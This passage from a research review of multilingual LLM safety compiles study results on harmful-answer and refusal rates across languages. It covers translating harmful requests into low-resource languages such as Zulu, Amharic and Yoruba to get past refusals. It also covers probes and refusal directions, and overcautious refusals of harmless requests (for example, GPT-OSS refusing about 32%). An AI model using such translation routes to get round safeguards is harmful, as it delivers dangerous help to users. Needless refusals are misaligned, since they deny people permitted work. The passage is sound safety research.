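| Vietnamese | 7.9% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Arabic | 6.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Korean | 9.8% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Thai | 18.1% | 2.5% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Bengali | 28.3% | 8.3% | 12.7% | 4.1% |
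| Swahili | 7.9% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Javanese | 8.6% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 13.3% |

They conclude that harmful answers are about three times as common in languages with little web text (the last three rows) as in those with a lot (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). For ChatGPT, the ratio is this high because of Bengali. ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers in Swahili and Javanese was about 8%, lower than in Thai or Korean. Translation quality seems to matter little, since machine translation raised ChatGPT's average rate over the nine languages by only about one percentage point.

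*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested the same version of GPT-4 on 520 requests, machine-translated into 12 languages, and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53.1% of the requests in Zulu, 43.1% in Scots Gaelic, 28.8% in Hmong and 16.0% in Guarani. The rate was 1.0% in English and at most 13.3% in the other eight languages. The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the four weakest languages. The average rate across those four is 35%. The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. In Bengali, for example, GPT-4's rate was 12.7% in one and 13.3% in the other.

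### Figures from 2026

Some newer open models show almost no gap. Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight models on two sets of harmful requests, one with 200 requests in 60 languages and one with 500 in 44. The table shows how often each model gave harmful help in English and, on average, in translation. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests in the 200-request set. These requests copy the wording of harmful ones but replace the harmful parts.

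| Model | 200 requests, English | 200 requests, translated | 500 requests, English | 500 requests, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
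| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 25.1% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, has no gap partly because it refuses so many requests, including harmless ones. The last column probably overstates refusals of harmless requests, because native or fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Qwen 3.5 is the better example, with low rates in all languages and few needless refusals on this set, though it refused 17% of harmless requests on the larger one.

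An average over dozens of languages can hide the worst cases. Aziz and colleagues report the share of 572 harmful requests that three older models refused in each of 23 languages, 11 of which are in this table:

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| Chinese | 81.3% | 92.1% | 82.0% |
| Japanese | 80.8% | 89.7% | 57.0% |
| Korean | 77.3% | 88.3% | 50.5% |
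| Hindi | 66.3% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 74.3% | 44.8% |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 66.6% | 20.8% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |

These rates are probably slightly too high. In a sample of 600 answers, the automatic judge counted 146 refusals and human annotators counted 127.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes, using human annotators, that found a smaller gap. The institutes gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B up to 699 prompts per language in ten languages. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable (the report doesn't identify which is which). Every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. On privacy, English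 scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Some of the prompts were harmless, which makes a high score easier, and the test included only Swahili from the six weakest languages in Aziz and colleagues' table.

### Four explanations

Each of four explanations predicts something that a researcher could observe:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
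|---|---|
| The harmful meaning never forms in the middle layers | Hidden states for harmful and harmless requests look alike |
| The meaning forms but doesn't trigger a refusal | A probe separates the requests, yet the model answers both, and strengthening the signal restores refusals |
| Refusal training didn't cover the language | A few refusal examples in the language close the gap, and languages with such examples do better than similar ones without |
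| The answer is too poor to count as harmful help | The model neither refuses nor gives usable information |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same language. Missing refusal training, for example, could produce a finished model in which researchers find that a harmful meaning triggers no refusal. Poor answers can't explain why harmful answers are more common in some languages, since nonsense reduces the number of harmful answers. But they can make a low refusal rate look more dangerous than it is.

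### Whether the model recognises the harm

The best test uses requests that differ only in whether they are harmful. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length, machine-translated the pairs from English into 17 languages, and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a successor to Aya 23. Llama failed to refuse 15% of the harmful requests in Hindi, 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba.

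They then trained a probe for each language and layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For 13 of the languages, including Swahili, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in all three models. For Yoruba and Zulu it fell close to 0.5 in the late layers. In Guaraní, harmful and harmless requests hardly separated at any layer.

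For the languages with the least training text, the harmful meaning may fail to form, or may fade before the model answers. In the other languages, the models appear to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence for this is weaker in Swahili, where Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful requests and the two kinds of request lay closer together than in comparable languages. A probe might also respond to particular harmful words, which the harmless versions lack, even if the model doesn't represent the meaning of the whole request.

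Aziz and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests stayed distinguishable even in Yoruba, which seems to contradict this. But they looked only at the layer where removing their harm direction reduced refusals most (layer 10 of 32 in Llama), while Ifebi and colleagues found that the signal was lost in later layers. Aziz and colleagues also took their harmful and harmless requests from separate sources, which could have helped the probe tell them apart.

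### From recognising harm to refusing

In Amharic, Qwen 2.5 rarely refuses harmful requests, even though a classifier can usually detect the harm from the model's hidden states. It refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not distinguish between the two. The classifier, which Aziz and colleagues had adjusted with 64 Amharic examples, correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests.

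Strengthening the shared harm direction restores many refusals in Qwen, though languages with little training text need a larger increase than English or German. In Amharic, however, the model still answered 52.1% of all harmful requests after this strengthening, even though the classifier had flagged them.

A weak signal may not be the only reason refusals are weaker in some languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines Sarvam-30B, a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, and finds that it recognises harm and writes a refusal at different depths. A probe identified the language of a prompt with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. Harmful and harmless requests separate most clearly around layer 9, where the hidden state has lost much of its information about the prompt's language. The change in the hidden state that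 accompanies a refusal grows mainly in later layers. It is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

Adding the harm direction at layer 10 of Sarvam made refusal words more likely under the logit lens, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. This differs from the result in Qwen, possibly because the two studies added different directions. Aziz and colleagues computed theirs from languages in which the models usually refuse, so it may contain part of the refusal as well as the recognition of harm.

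Other studies also place the problem between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, suppressing a small set of neurons shared by several languages simultaneously weakened safety in many languages with less training text. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes harmful requests in these languages as failing to reach the internal pathways that produce refusals. But how much languages share safety processing varies by model. According to *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), they share it most in the middle layers, while the safety signal is strongest in other layers. The paper also reports that a common refusal mechanism breaks down in models that represent harmless requests in a more language-specific way than harmful ones.

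*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extends earlier work on refusal directions to languages such as Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. It finds that how well a direction transfers depends on how well safety training worked in the language it came from, and that geometrically similar directions don't always have similar effects on refusals.

### Languages in the refusal training

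Gemma 2's refusal rates are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the coverage explanation. Google fine-tuned it only on English prompts and answers, yet in Aziz and colleagues' test it refused 92.7% of harmful requests in Hindi and 86.2% in Swahili, far more than the other two models.

Llama 3.1's refusal rates don't follow safety-training coverage either. Meta safety-trained the model in eight languages, including German, Hindi and Thai but not Dutch, Greek or Hebrew. It refused 81.3% of harmful requests in German and 88.3% in Dutch. In Hindi and Thai, it refused 67.0% and 71.3%, fewer than in Greek (75.2%) or Hebrew (76.6%). Coverage could still matter if some of the eight languages received far fewer examples than others.

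Experiments that add training give stronger evidence for the coverage explanation. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on just 50 examples in each of ten languages, of which 30% dealt with unsafe requests. Its average rate of harmful answers in the nine languages other than English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. That is hardly enough text to teach the model Bengali or Thai, so it had probably lacked practice in refusing. However, the experiment had no English-only version for comparison. In a follow-up test, safety training also lowered accuracy on two general benchmarks, from 46.7% with no safety examples to 35.3% when all the examples were about safety.

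The results for SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, show why the effect of coverage is hard to isolate. The model gave harmful answers to 4.4% of requests in Thai, 2.9% in Vietnamese and 6.0% in Javanese, compared with 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili. But its developers had used the three Southeast Asian languages in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. About 60% of its Bengali and Swahili answers were invalid, so it barely knew those languages.

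*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) suggests that pretraining may determine whether a model recognises a harmful request, while safety training determines whether it then refuses. Testing this requires a breakdown of the training data by language and experiments that vary the two kinds of training separately.

Refusal training can reduce harmful answers even in languages it does not include. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on refusals and ordinary answers in 44 languages, and harmful answers fell nearly as much in languages outside the training set as in those inside it. This result agrees with the single-language training runs on Llama 3.1.

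### Answers too poor to help

Studies that count only harmful answers can make a weak model look safe. Llama 2's chat version gave harmful answers to 1.3% of Deng and colleagues' Bengali requests, but 40.6% of its answers were invalid. In Yong and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 28.8% of the Hmong requests and refused only 4.6%. Its answers to the remaining two thirds were unclear, often because it identified the language or translated the request instead of answering. If GPT-4 had known Hmong better, many of those answers might have been harmful.

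The opposite error is to treat every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, as Ifebi and colleagues do. They exclude incoherent answers, but their automatic check covers only an answer's language, length and character validity, so a meaningless answer in fluent-looking Yoruba would pass. This may be one reason they report no refusals from Llama 3.1 in Yoruba while Aziz and colleagues report 20.8%, though the two studies also used different requests and judges.

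A model can refuse a request because it doesn't understand it. Qwen 2.5 refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, more than in Swahili or Khmer, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so it may not have understood many of the requests.

Human readers can detect such problems, and in the joint government test they found more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. But poor language skills don't remove the danger. Yong and colleagues report that many of GPT-4's harmful answers in its weakest languages were coherent and on topic, though less detailed than its answers to English prompts designed to get past its safeguards. The translation barrier, where a model represents the right concept but fails to turn it into the right word in its last layers, would probably damage a long harmful answer more than a refusal, which needs only a stock sentence.

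### Whether English-centred processing causes the gap

English-centred processing could strengthen or weaken refusals in other languages. It should help English refusal training carry over to a Swahili request, but a poor conversion into English-like representations could distort the request too much to trigger a refusal. Researchers could test this by giving identical safety training to an English-dominated model and a balanced one, then comparing how much refusals weaken in each outside English. None of the studies above does this.

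The experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues come closest. They gave the same training data to Apertus 8B, which was trained on many languages, and to the mostly English Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the 200-request set, the average rate of harmful answers across languages fell from 10.3% to 1.4% in Apertus, from 21.5% to 2.9% in Olmo and from 15.9% to 2.0% in Llama. The three models ended up with similar rates, but the training covered 44 languages, so they hardly had to transfer anything from English. Their developers had also given them different safety training beforehand, and the published averages don't separate English from the other languages.

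Oppong and colleagues' study of four African languages included AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen adapted to African languages. Like ordinary Qwen 2.5, it retained little of the English refusal direction. Training on more text in a language therefore doesn't seem to be enough to connect that language to refusals learned in English, though the adaptation could also have weakened the original safety training.

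Among released models, a stronger English phase isn't associated with a larger gap. Schut and colleagues found that Gemma 2 passed more words through English than Llama 3.1 did. Yet Gemma 2 refused 70.3% of harmful requests in the six languages with the least web text, compared with 32.5% for Llama 3.1. Schut and colleagues used larger versions of both models than Aziz and colleagues did, and the two companies trained refusals differently. Apertus has a gap even though probes find little English in its middle layers. On the 500-request set, its 70B version gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests in English and 14.2% in translation. Conversely, *Language Defaults Before Content* found that the middle layers of the 9B version of Qwen 3.5 default to English, while the 27B version has almost no gap.
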